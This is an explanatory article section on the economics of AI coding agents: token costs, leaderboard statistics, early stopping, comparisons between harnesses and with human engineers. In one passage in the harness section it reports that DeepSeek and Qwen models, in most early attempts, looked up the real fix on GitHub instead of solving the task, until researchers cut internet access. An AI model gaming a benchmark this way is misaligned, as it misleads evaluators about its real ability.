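Whether a team should switch to AutoCodeRover depends on whether anyone is waiting for the result. With both kinds of time added together, Agentless took about 13 minutes longer per issue and resolved ten more issues in every hundred, so each additional solution took about 2.2 hours of extra machine time. The tokens for one attempt cost less than two cents with either harness. A team that works through its issues overnight should choose Agentless, but if a developer on $60 an hour waits for it, each additional solution would cost about $133 in wages. Fan and colleagues switched off parallel processing to get clean measurements, but in practice Agentless could run many of its tests side by side and lose much less time.

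The choice of model mattered as much as the harness. SWE-Agent resolved 28% of the issues with Qwen3-32B but 10% with GPT-4o-mini, even though it sent GPT-4o-mini 18 times as many tokens. A model that writes more per call can also use fewer tokens overall. In AutoCodeRover, Qwen3-32B wrote nearly four times as much per call as Llama-3.3-70B because it reasons at length before answering. But it needed only 15 calls per issue to Llama's 38, and used less than a fifth as many tokens in total.

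### Why long attempts cost so much

The number of calls matters because most agents resend the whole conversation with each one. Suppose the opening instructions are *a* tokens long and each step adds *d* tokens. The first call reads *a* tokens, the second *a* + *d*, the third *a* + 2*d*, and so on. Over *n* calls, the model reads

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a + (i-1)d\right] = an + d\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

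For the invented 30-step session used earlier to explain bills (*a* = 10,000, *d* = 2,000), this gives 1.17 million tokens. A 60-step session would need 4.14 million, or 3.5 times as many. As sessions get longer, the squared term dominates, and doubling the number of steps comes close to quadrupling the input.

Fan and colleagues call this the "token snowball". In their experiment, SWE-Agent called GPT-4o-mini 181 times per issue and sent it an average of 45,000 tokens per call. Agentless called the same model 82 times per issue but sent only about 360 tokens per call, because it asks separate questions at fixed points in its procedure instead of continuing one conversation. Fan and colleagues also suspect that a history full of stale material distracts the model and leads to more calls, but they didn't test this.

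Caching lowers the cost of rereading but doesn't change how that cost grows as a session gets longer. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, rereading a cached token costs a twenty-fifth as much as storing it. In the invented session, the total cost of rereading would overtake the total cost of storing after about 50 steps. A raw token count like SWE-Effi's weights reread and new tokens equally, so it penalises long conversations much more heavily than a bill with caching would.

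### What failed attempts cost

A long attempt that ends in failure can be very expensive. In 14 of the 15 pairings of agent and model that Fan and colleagues tested, failures used more tokens on average than successes. Their main example is SWE-Agent with GPT-4o-mini, which averaged 8.9 million tokens per failure and 1.9 million per success. That ratio of about 4.7 is far from typical, since the median across all 15 pairings is about 1.6. This pairing also resolved only five of 50 issues, so its average for successes comes from a small sample.

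Harnesses that follow a fixed procedure have less opportunity to prolong a failed run. Agentless with GPT-4o-mini used 58,000 tokens when it failed and 54,000 when it succeeded, and its successes took longer. With the same model, Agentless-Mini, which always makes two calls per issue, used fewer tokens on failures than on successes.

Newer agents fail less often, but their failures are still expensive. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TokenEconomizer*, examined 60 SWE-bench tasks and found that the ten failures took up 32% of the spending, so a failure cost about 2.4 times as much as a success. If a failure costs *k* times as much as a success and the pass rate is *R*, then the share of spending that goes on failures is

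$$\frac{k(1-R)}{k(1-R) + R}$$

For SWE-Agent with GPT-4o-mini, about 98% of the tokens went on failures. The drop from 98% to 32% comes mostly from better pass rates.

Agents fail mostly on hard tasks, which would cost more even if the agents succeeded, so expensive failures don't prove that agents waste money. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026), which compared the costs of SWE-bench tasks across 34 runs, attempts at the 20 hardest tasks cost $4.38 on average, compared with $2.59 for the 27 tasks of medium difficulty. A fairer test of waste would compare the costs of an agent's successful and failed attempts at the same task.

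### Which differences a leaderboard can establish

Srinivasan and Menzies extracted 58,197 records from Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which publishes its run logs. Each record covers one run's attempt at one task. They then recalculated the costs at a single set of prices. For SWE-bench, this left 34 runs on the same 48 tasks. The run with the highest score cost $170.78. Another cost $34.16, a fifth as much, and solved seven fewer tasks, so it scored 14.6 percentage points lower. Srinivasan and Menzies could not statistically distinguish the two runs.

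They used McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks where one run succeeded and the other failed. If both runs were equally good, each such task would be like a coin toss. The probability that all *m* of them would favour the same run is

$$p = 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m$$

If one run solves every task the other solves plus five more, *p* = 0.063. With six more, *p* falls to 0.031, below the customary threshold of 0.05, so on 48 tasks no gap smaller than 12.5 points can be statistically significant. Larger gaps often aren't significant either, because each run usually solves some tasks that the other doesn't. For example, if one run alone solved ten tasks and the other alone solved three, the gap would be seven tasks but *p* would be 0.09. Srinivasan and Menzies also applied a stricter threshold because they compared many pairs. They estimate that, even without it, a test on these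 48 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true gap is at least 20.7 points.

Agentless's lead over AutoCodeRover in SWE-Effi is no better supported. The lead is ten percentage points on 50 issues, or five issues, and passing the test requires a lead of at least six.

Srinivasan and Menzies repeated the analysis on six other benchmarks. They compared each system on the accuracy–cost frontier with the next more expensive one, and in 27 of 35 cases a statistical test could not confirm the gain in accuracy. This is partly because neighbours on a frontier tend to have similar scores, which get closer as more systems join the leaderboard. Among all pairs of SWE-bench runs, the test found a difference in about 60%. Differences are also easier to detect with more tasks. On USACO, a set of 307 competition problems, the test confirmed all four gains along the frontier.

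For most unresolved pairs on SWE-bench, one system could be much better than the other, but the benchmark is too small to show it. The data were precise enough to place the true difference within 10 points either way for only 4.8% of pairs.

A buyer still has to pick one of the systems. Going by the scores alone, the HAL leader solves seven more tasks for an extra $136.62, or about $20 per additional solution. Its real advantage is probably smaller, because the best of 34 runs is likely to have benefited from some luck, but a team that values a fixed bug at $200 should still prefer it on this evidence. A significance test limits the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, but it doesn't account for how that mistake compares with the loss from choosing the worse agent, which for this team could be much greater than the savings.

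### Errors in the published costs

Leaderboard costs can also be wrong. Srinivasan and Menzies compared HAL's published costs with their own reconstructions for 333 runs. The median ratio of published to reconstructed cost was 1.00, but one run had a published cost of $489.29 and a reconstructed cost of $41.76, a ratio of 11.7. Another run had a ratio of 9.9. In both, the logged totals suggest that cached tokens were counted twice. This error inflates costs most for agents with long conversation histories, because most of their input comes from the cache.

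Outdated prices caused another kind of discrepancy. HAL had priced 16 runs of OpenAI's o3 model at $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI later cut these prices to $2 and $8. The published costs may have been accurate at the time, but they are five times what someone choosing o3 now would pay for the same tokens.

The reconstructed costs are estimates, not billed amounts. Forty-two runs had no usable token records, and Srinivasan and Menzies made assumptions about caching where the logs were incomplete. They counted only the model provider's charges, leaving out hosting, outside tools and the time people spend on review.

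Evaluators who save money by testing on only some of the tasks can also misjudge the cost of a full run. Medium-difficulty tasks are the most useful for comparing accuracy, because nearly every agent solves the easy tasks and fails the hard ones, but medium tasks cost less to run than hard ones. On SWE-bench, the estimated cost of a full run was 20.4% too low when based on medium tasks alone and 1.5% too low when based on a random sample. Srinivasan and Menzies recommend using a separate random sample to estimate cost.

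### Choosing an agent without running every test

Running all 34 configurations on all 48 tasks cost about $5,400 at the reconstructed prices. Srinivasan and Menzies tested several cheaper ways to choose an agent, and successive halving was usually the best. This method spends the same small sum on running each candidate on randomly chosen tasks. It then drops the lower-scoring half and divides the next sum among the rest, repeating until one is left. Because poor candidates are dropped early, most of the money goes to comparing the good ones.

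To test the methods, Srinivasan and Menzies replayed them on the recorded results with different evaluation budgets and limits on what the chosen agent could cost to run. They counted a choice as a success if the agent was within the limit and its accuracy was indistinguishable, on the full data, from that of the best affordable agent. On SWE-bench, successive halving reached an 80% success rate after spending $354, or 6.6% of the cost of running everything. Reaching the same rate by testing all the candidates on a random selection of tasks cost $756.

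The definition of success is lenient. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, no two runs were statistically distinguishable, so any choice within budget counted as a success. With a quarter of the full budget on SWE-bench, successive halving found the best agent only 60.5% of the time, although its choices were on average just 1.4 points worse than the best. The replay also gave each method the cost of a task in advance, which is impossible in a live test. Without that information, successive halving was the cheapest method on four of the seven benchmarks, rather than cheapest or tied on all seven.

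Even a $354 evaluation costs too much for a team with few issues to fix. The HAL leader costs about $2.85 more per issue than its rival, so a team that chose the rival would need to run it on about 124 issues to save what the evaluation cost.

### Stopping early

If failures take up a third of the spending, an agent that recognised a hopeless attempt could save a lot of money by giving up. A fixed step limit is the simplest way to force it to stop, but it also cuts off attempts that would have succeeded. *EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a limit based on how many steps agents had taken on earlier tasks, which could be extended once. This limit cut costs by 41.4% on average and lowered the pass rate by 10.7 points.

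To build their own method, EET, they first ran agents on 207 other issues and had a model summarise each successful attempt. For each new issue, EET finds the most similar old one and shows its summary to the agent. After every edit or test run, the agent states its confidence that the issue is fixed, and it stops if that confidence is high enough. If a harness generates several patches and chooses among them, EET also stops it from generating more once a patch looks either very good or hopeless.

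On the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, EET reduced the cost of six combinations of harness and model by 19.3% to 55.1%. The pass rate fell for only one combination, by 0.2 points. The two largest gains in pass rate, both more than seven points, were for Agentless, which started from lower pass rates than the other harnesses. The cost figures cover only the 500 test issues, so a team with no past runs for EET to learn from would also have to pay to generate some.

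Guo and colleagues tested what the summaries contributed by removing them from Trae Agent, a harness that writes several patches, while keeping the stopping rule. Costs then fell by 58.9% instead of 28.2%, but the pass rate dropped by 10.4 points. Compared with the full method, stopping without the summaries saves only $50 in total and leaves 52 more bugs unfixed. Hardly any team would accept saving less than a dollar for each of those bugs, yet this version scores better on cost-of-pass, at about $0.24 per solution instead of $0.35.

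While an agent is working on a patch, EET stops the agent only when confidence in the patch is high. The saving therefore comes from skipping further work on finished patches, and rarely from detecting hopeless attempts. Giving up on low-confidence patches carries some risk, because between 8.7% and 13.8% of patches with a confidence below 40 out of 100 were correct.

Another option is to give a task to a small model first and pass it to a large one if the small one fails. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* simulates this with recorded runs of GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters) and GLM-4.7 (355 billion). If the small model exceeds a time limit or its patch fails the tests, the large model starts the task from scratch. Over 466 SWE-bench tasks, the simulated approach reduced compute from 2,585 to 2,160 GPU-hours, or 16.4%, and raised the pass rate from 71.2%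 to 73.4%.

The pass rate couldn't have fallen in this simulation, because it uses the benchmark's hidden tests to check the small model's patch and counts a task as solved if either model can solve it. A real team doesn't have those tests, so it would sometimes accept a wrong patch from the small model or pay for a reviewer to check it. The time limit also matters less than the name "timeout cascade" suggests. The largest saving came with a two-hour limit, which was already the maximum for any run, so most switches happened because the small model's patch failed the hidden tests rather than because time ran out.

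At that setting, the average task took 84.5 minutes, compared with 41.6 for the large model alone. The cascade saves 0.91 GPU-hours per task but adds 43 minutes. If a GPU-hour costs $3, the saving is worthwhile only when an hour of delay costs less than about $3.80. Even that threshold is too high, because the calculation treats each task as if it had the GPUs to itself, when as many as 30 tasks shared them. The cascade therefore suits unattended work, which is also the use the paper recommends.

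Microsoft's TokenEconomizer is designed to find savings across a series of tasks in the same codebase. *Helping AI coding agents work smarter, for less* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an open-source plugin that builds on past sessions so that agents don't keep relearning the same lessons. It gives the agent short facts about the project, such as the command that runs its tests. It also hides tools that the agent never uses, whose descriptions would otherwise take up space in every call, and checks for attempts that have got stuck.

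Li and colleagues tested the plugin on 277 SWE-bench tasks in chronological order, with five combinations of agent and model. It cut costs by 18.4% to 30.9%, after counting its own cost. The pass rate rose in four of the combinations and fell by one point in the fifth, which used Claude Opus 4.8. Setting the models to low reasoning effort saved more, between 31% and 46%, but lowered the pass rate by 3.6 to 10.3 points. In five of the six codebases, the plugin initially made Claude Code more expensive, but by the sixth task it was saving money in all of them.

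Watching for stuck attempts contributed the least. On its own, it saved 7.1% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.4% with Opus 4.8, while hiding unused tools saved 13.2% and 17.7%. The watcher checks for repeated error messages and unusually long runs, then uses a model to judge whether the agent is stuck. If so, it first suggests a different approach and ends the attempt only if the problem recurs. This caution is necessary because successful attempts often look stuck too. In the 60 tasks that Li and colleagues examined, 36 of the 50 successful attempts had run into the same error more than once. More than half of the money spent after a first repeated error went to attempts that succeeded.

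## How the cost of agents compares with the cost of human engineers

The importance of a cost difference between two agents depends on what a person would cost for the same task. Researchers have estimated the cost of human work from timed trials and wages, and from payments to freelancers.

### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares agents with people using a measure called the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it with 170 tasks, which take a person anywhere from one second to 30 hours. They had skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, *t*. Each agent then attempted every task about eight times, and they fitted this curve to its results:

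$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The fit gives each agent its own *h* and *β*. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is σ(0), or one half, so *h*, the time horizon, is the length of task that the agent completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons for an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter.

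METR's public data cover 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that the time humans take on these tasks is a good overall guide to how hard they are for AI, though the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, calculate that the time horizon of leading models has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. The highest estimate, for a model released in April 2026, is 17.4 hours, but METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. According to Malo and colleagues, METR no longer actively updates the series, so it doesn't cover the newest models.

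Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. METR doesn't publish the agents' times, which vary with the provider and the setup. The horizon also doesn't measure how much the agent spent. In a note on metrics, METR (2026) says that giving models enough tokens to reach a plateau is like reporting their score at a high level of spending. The alternative is to fix a score and report the least spending that reaches it. Two agents with the same horizon could differ a hundredfold in that minimum spending.

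Kwa and colleagues made one cost comparison, pricing human labor at $143.61 an hour, based on the pay of a mid-level Google engineer. More than 80% of successful agent runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost. The figure leaves out failed runs.

### Ord's hourly cost

If agents take on tasks three times as long and spend three times as much on each, their cost per task rises but remains the same fraction of a person's wage for the work. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord examines whether spending has grown faster than agents' horizon, the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in hours of human work. He calculates an hourly cost by dividing the spending *C* that an agent needs to reach a horizon *H* by *H*. An agent that needs $20 to reach a two-hour horizon costs $10 an hour, even if it finishes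 in ten minutes.

Ord couldn't use METR's total spending, because METR often keeps a model running long after more spending has stopped helping. He worked instead from a chart, published with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, of the horizon each model reaches at each level of spending. Both axes are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. For each model, Ord found the line that just touches its curve. The point of contact, which he calls the sweet spot, is where *C*/*H* is lowest:

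$$\frac{d\ln H}{d\ln C} = 1$$

At the sweet spot, 1% more spending extends the horizon by 1%. On an S-shaped curve, this point has the lowest average cost. Ord describes it as the point where diminishing returns set in, though on such a curve they set in somewhat earlier. The curve flattens further along, where Ord marks a saturation point at which it takes 10% more spending to extend the horizon by 1%.

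On this chart, a human engineer costs at least $120 an hour. At their sweet spots, the models cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Costs are much higher near the models' limits. Grok 4 costs $13 an hour at the start of its plateau, and o3 costs $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. Making its horizon 2.7 times as long therefore requires a 25-fold increase in its spending limit per task, from about $10 to $240.

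Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concludes that METR's trend partly reflects spending that can't be sustained. He acknowledges that the chart has few models, that he fitted no trend line and that he didn't plot cost against release date. He also suspected that the costs for OpenAI's reasoning models were several times too high, because METR had estimated them from the price of the older o1.

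### The cost of the tasks that agents solve

A reply to Ord uses METR's records of individual runs and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It multiplies the tokens used in each run by the model's price, then divides that cost by what a person would have cost for the same task. It then takes the median ratio over the tasks that each model solved and that were close in length to the model's time horizon.

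For current frontier models in that analysis, the ratio is about 3%, so a task worth $120 of an engineer's time costs about $3.60. The ratio shows no upward trend as horizons grow from minutes to hours. Among solved tasks, it falls as tasks get longer, though the reply attributes this partly to selection, since the long tasks that a model manages to solve may be the cheap ones.

The reply also recalculates the horizon with a cap on spending. The chance of an affordable success on a task of length *t* is

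$$P(\text{solved and affordable}) = P(\text{solved}) \times P(\text{affordable} \mid \text{solved})$$

with a separate logistic curve for each factor. The affordable horizon is the longest task for which the product is at least one half. With no cap, or with caps from a quarter down to a thirty-second of human cost, this horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months since 2024. The tightest cap allows only $3.75 for each $120 hour of human work. Some models drop out of the trend under the tighter caps, but enough recent ones remain.

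The prices in this analysis are approximate. METR's records give only the total number of tokens, so the analysis assumes an even split between input and output. This would tend to overstate a coding agent's cost, because most of its tokens are input, which is cheaper. For a few runs with exact costs, the estimates were reasonably close.

### Why the two analyses disagree

Ord and the reply differ mainly in how they measure the cost of an hour's work. Ord uses the limit on what a model may spend on any one task, while the reply uses what the model actually spent on tasks near its horizon. The limit can be much higher than typical spending. Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon and spends $1 for each hour a human would need on every task it solves. It also solves a few eight-hour tasks, which lengthen its horizon because the curve is fitted to tasks of every length. A $2 limit would stop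 the agent before it finished those tasks, so it needs an $8 limit to reach its full horizon. Ord's method gives $8 divided by two hours, or $4 an hour, which is four times the hourly rate the agent actually spent.

GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but it needs a spending limit of more than $10 to reach a time horizon in that range. Ord's method overstates the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64 for the models the reply examines, according to the reply's estimates. Ord's upward trend also relies heavily on o3 and GPT-5, the two models whose costs METR estimated from o1's price.

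The reply is more convincing about what a buyer would pay for work that agents can already do. Ord's numbers better describe the cost of pushing a model to its limit, which does seem to be high. But the 3% figure covers only successes, and a buyer also pays for failures. At the horizon, there is one failure for every success. If a failure costs 2.4 times as much as a success, as it did in the 60 SWE-bench tasks that Li and colleagues examined, the agent costs about 10% as much as a human per solved task. Including failures in the reply's own data raised the median noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but hardly at all for most other models.

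Even at 10% of the human cost per solved task, agents are cheap enough to weaken part of the case against pass rates. Suppose a team has the agent try each task once and a person do the half that fail. Ignoring review costs, the agent's attempts come to about 5% of the cost of having people do every task, and the human work comes to 50%. Making the agent free would save 5 points, but raising its success rate from 50% to 60% would save about 10. For work like this, a buyer who chose by pass rate alone would usually choose well.

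### Whose time the comparison uses

The low ratios depend on human completion times that are probably too long for many real jobs, because METR mostly timed people who were new to the code. Kwa and colleagues also used real issues from one of METR's own projects. On the four issues where both groups were timed, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. For example, one fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

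At $143.61 an hour, that fix costs $12 from the maintainer and $194 from the contractor. An agent at 3% of the contractor's cost would cost $5.82. A maintainer then has to check the result, which took an average of 3.5 minutes per attempt, or $8.38. The total is $14.20, so it would be cheaper for the maintainer to fix the bug without the agent, even if the agent never failed. Four issues are far too few for a general estimate, but the calculation shows that agents compare much better with a freelancer who has never seen the project than with the engineer who wrote it.

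Agents could also fail at work that maintainers found trivial. A maintainer took five minutes to resolve an issue that required adding simple comments to ten files, but the models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) didn't complete it in about 30 attempts.

### Falling prices and larger budgets

High costs at the limit may not last long. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that every model in Ord's analysis was state of the art when it came out, so the analysis can't show how quickly the same ability gets cheaper. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given ability falls five- to tenfold each year. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 used 5 million to reach about the same score that December, at about a third of the cost. Malo and colleagues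 report a much faster fall on the Aider coding benchmark, where the cheapest run that solved at least 60% of the tasks went from $186.50 to $4.80 in eight months.

If Epoch AI's estimate holds, an agent that costs ten times as much as a person would cost the same as the person after 12 to 17 months. Ord's worry would then be about the delay between the first demonstration of an ability and its ordinary use. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall in cost, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on them.

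Agents compare less favourably with human engineers on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. METR (July 2026) proposed measuring this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. METR tested this measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that a further 1% improvement would cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour, based on about 16 hours of work at $150 an hour.

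The agents could spend up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The estimated expenditure horizons ran from zero to $3,300. The better agents were therefore worth using for the first few thousand dollars, after which a person would have achieved more with the same money. This is the flattening that Ord saw in METR's chart, and a benchmark that stops at a pass mark can't detect it. But the result comes from a single project, the cost of human work is very uncertain, and METR didn't test the strongest models released since. The agents also worked alone, unlike in METR's trials with developers who use AI tools.

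### Scoring by what a freelancer earned

SWE-Lancer, which Miserendino and colleagues released in 2025, uses market prices for human work. Kwa and colleagues describe it as 1,400 freelance software tasks from Upwork, with real payouts totaling over $1 million, an average of about $700 per task. A model that completes a task is credited with the payout.

Weighting tasks by payout can change a score considerably. If a benchmark has 90 tasks that pay $100 each and ten that pay $5,000 each, a model that solves only the $100 tasks has a pass rate of 90% but earns about 15% of the money. A payout is also a rough estimate of what a solved task is worth.

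However, the earnings are revenue, with no expenses subtracted. A model that spends $10 to earn $700 gets the same credit as one that spends $600. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) says a full deployment cost would also need to account for factors including the client's criteria for accepting the work, the cost of repairs and the risk of failure. The payouts also come from a market where people did the work. If agents can do a $700 job for a few dollars, competition should push the price down, and the benchmark's million dollars would overstate what anyone could still earn.

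Later reports have often left out dollar figures. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, a late-2025 review of the OpenAI model of that name, reports that the model scored 79.9% on the SWE-Lancer tasks in which it writes the code itself, but this score comes without a cost figure. OpenAI ran its launch evaluations at the model's highest reasoning setting, which allows the longest reasoning.

### What is left of the saving after a person checks the work

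An agent's attempt at a task usually costs far less than paying a person to do it. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people who charged an average of $24.79 per task with agents in the OpenHands harness, which cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. *GDPval* found an even wider gap and estimated how much of it would remain after accounting for human review.

The estimates cover 220 tasks from 44 occupations, most of them outside software. An expert took an average of 404 minutes per task, which cost $361. Other experts compared the model's work with the human's without being told which was which. Their reviews took 109 minutes and cost $86. The table shows how many times cheaper the work becomes with each model, so a figure below 1 means using the model costs more than having the expert do everything.

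| Model | Rated better than the expert | Model's bill alone | One attempt, then expert redoes failures | Retry until good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-5 itself costs only about $0.76 per task. Adding $86 for review and $220 for redoing 61% of the tasks brings the total to $307, compared with $361 for the expert alone. If GPT-5 cost ten times as much, the saving would shrink only from a factor of 1.18 to 1.15. If its win rate were 70%, the saving would grow to a factor of 1.85. Even a model that always won would make the work only about 4.2 times cheaper, because someone would still spend nearly two hours checking each result.

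The last column is probably too optimistic, like any cost-of-pass based on an average success rate. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its time horizon and always failed on another third. GDPval identifies an error in the other direction, because a professional who has read one bad answer can write a better prompt and check the next answer faster.

The redo rule also puts the models at a disadvantage because it discards any work that isn't better than the expert's, including ties. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing entries, they judged only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic, and the most common verdict was acceptable but weaker than the human version. If the buyer accepted adequate work and the expert redid only the bad and catastrophic entries, at most 18% of all tasks would need redoing and the work would become about 2.4 times cheaper.

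GDPval's cost estimates leave out the time a supervisor would spend reviewing human work. Adding the same $86 review to everything the expert produces raises GPT-5's saving only from 1.18 to 1.24. The estimates also leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which could be much larger. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries as catastrophic, and one such mistake that a reviewer missed might cost more than hundreds of tasks had saved. Nor do the estimates include the time a person spends writing full instructions for each task. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length.

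Pricing human work by the minute is a simplification. In the simulated teams of *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), developers draw a salary however much they produce, while agents cost money only when they work. When an agent saves a salaried engineer an hour, the company still pays the full salary, plus the agent's bill. It benefits financially only if it hires fewer people or the engineer spends the hour on something worth more than the bill.

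## Experiments that keep the model fixed and change the software around it

Two leaderboard entries usually differ in both model and harness, so a cost gap between them could come from either. Researchers can separate the two by running one model on the same tasks in several harnesses. If the harnesses score about the same but cost different amounts, a buyer who sees only the pass rate would miss the difference in cost. Scores also vary between identical runs, so researchers need to repeat runs with nothing changed to judge whether a difference in score comes from the harness.

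### Identical runs with different results

*SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced the harness of that name, reports six runs of one setup with GPT-4 on the 300-task version of SWE-bench. The agent solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks in each run, but it solved 32.7% at least once, so it solved many tasks in only some of the runs. *AgentLens* (2026) found the same pattern with a newer model. Although the overall score barely changed over five identical runs, 16 of the 32 test scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others.

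In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this on a much larger scale by running three models in two harnesses, ten times each, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup. Setting the temperature to zero didn't help. It should make a model always choose its most likely next token, but rounding and the way servers group requests still alter the calculation slightly. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to try different solutions. A published gain of two or three points from a single run could therefore be luck.

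### Three harnesses and seven models

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used reruns as their baseline. They ran seven models in three harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source product OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. They dropped eight SWE-bench Verified tasks that need a public web service and split the rest into 45 hard tasks, which annotators had expected to take a person more than an hour, and 447 others. All seven models attempted the hard tasks, and four also attempted the others. They cut off internet access after finding that in 71% of early attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the model had looked up the real fix on GitHub.

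No harness was best overall. Averaged over the seven models, the largest gap between two harnesses on the hard tasks was 1.5 points, well within the noise. Liu and Han also counted the tasks that flipped between pass and fail from one run to another. At the median, 13% of the hard tasks flipped when the same setup was rerun, 13% when the harness was changed, and 26% when the model was changed.

Costs followed a different pattern. The table shows the number of hard tasks passed in each run and the ratio of the cost per attempt in the most expensive harness to that in the cheapest. Liu and Han priced each run's tokens at the vendor's list prices. The two Qwen models have no price because Liu and Han ran them on their own servers.

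| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Highest cost ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 3.2, then 4.0 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 1.7, then 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21, 23 | 22 | 19 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 | 1.08 |

For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the gap shrank to 3% on the 447 other tasks. Similar scores can therefore come with a fourfold difference in cost or almost none, depending on the model.

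The evidence that costs differ is stronger than the evidence that scores are the same. On the larger task set, Liu and Han could show that eight of the twelve score differences between tools running the same model were within five points in either direction, but five points can easily be worth more than the difference in cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost about 1.4 yuan (20 US cents) more per attempt than OpenCode and passed 41 of 90 attempts, compared with 36. If that lead is real, each additional solution cost about 25 yuan (less than $4), for a task that would take a person over an hour. But the lead could be due to chance, in which case the extra spending had no benefit, and the data aren't sufficient to tell.

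### Where the extra tokens come from

An agent resends its conversation at every step, so its total input depends on three things. One is the preamble, meaning the instructions and tool descriptions that go out with every call. The others are how much each step adds to the history and how many steps the agent takes. For GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Liu and Han measured all three (the last row is their steps multiplied by their average input per step):

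| | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble, in tokens | 16,600 | 800 | 7,000 |
| Tokens added to the history per step | 937 | 648 | 681 |
| Steps per task | 88 | 80 | 55 |
| Average input per step | 75,300 | 45,900 | 35,000 |
| Total input per task | 6.6 million | 3.7 million | 1.9 million |

Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent took nearly the same number of steps, but Claude Code sent about 29,000 more tokens per step. Its longer preamble accounts for just over half of the difference. Most of the rest is conversation history, because Claude Code seems to keep sending the model's own reasoning back to it. Liu and Han inferred this from the token counts and couldn't observe it directly. OpenCode was the cheapest, mainly because it finished in far fewer steps.

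With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite having the shortest preamble. The model took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. Because the tokens used to resend the history grow with roughly the square of the number of steps, the extra steps outweighed the other differences between the harnesses. With the measured preambles and growth rates, the earlier formula for a growing history gives roughly 10.4 million input tokens for mini-SWE-agent and 8.8 million for Claude Code. This result could not have been predicted from the harnesses alone, since the number of steps depends on how a particular model works with a particular set of tools.

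The cost gap between harnesses also depends on the price of cached input. GLM's vendor charges 29% of the full input price for a cached token, and DeepSeek charges 3%. Claude Code's GLM runs cost 1.86 times as much as mini-SWE-agent's at GLM's prices and would have cost 2.09 times as much at DeepSeek's. The three harnesses ranked in the same order by cost under both price lists.

### When the harness does change the pass rate

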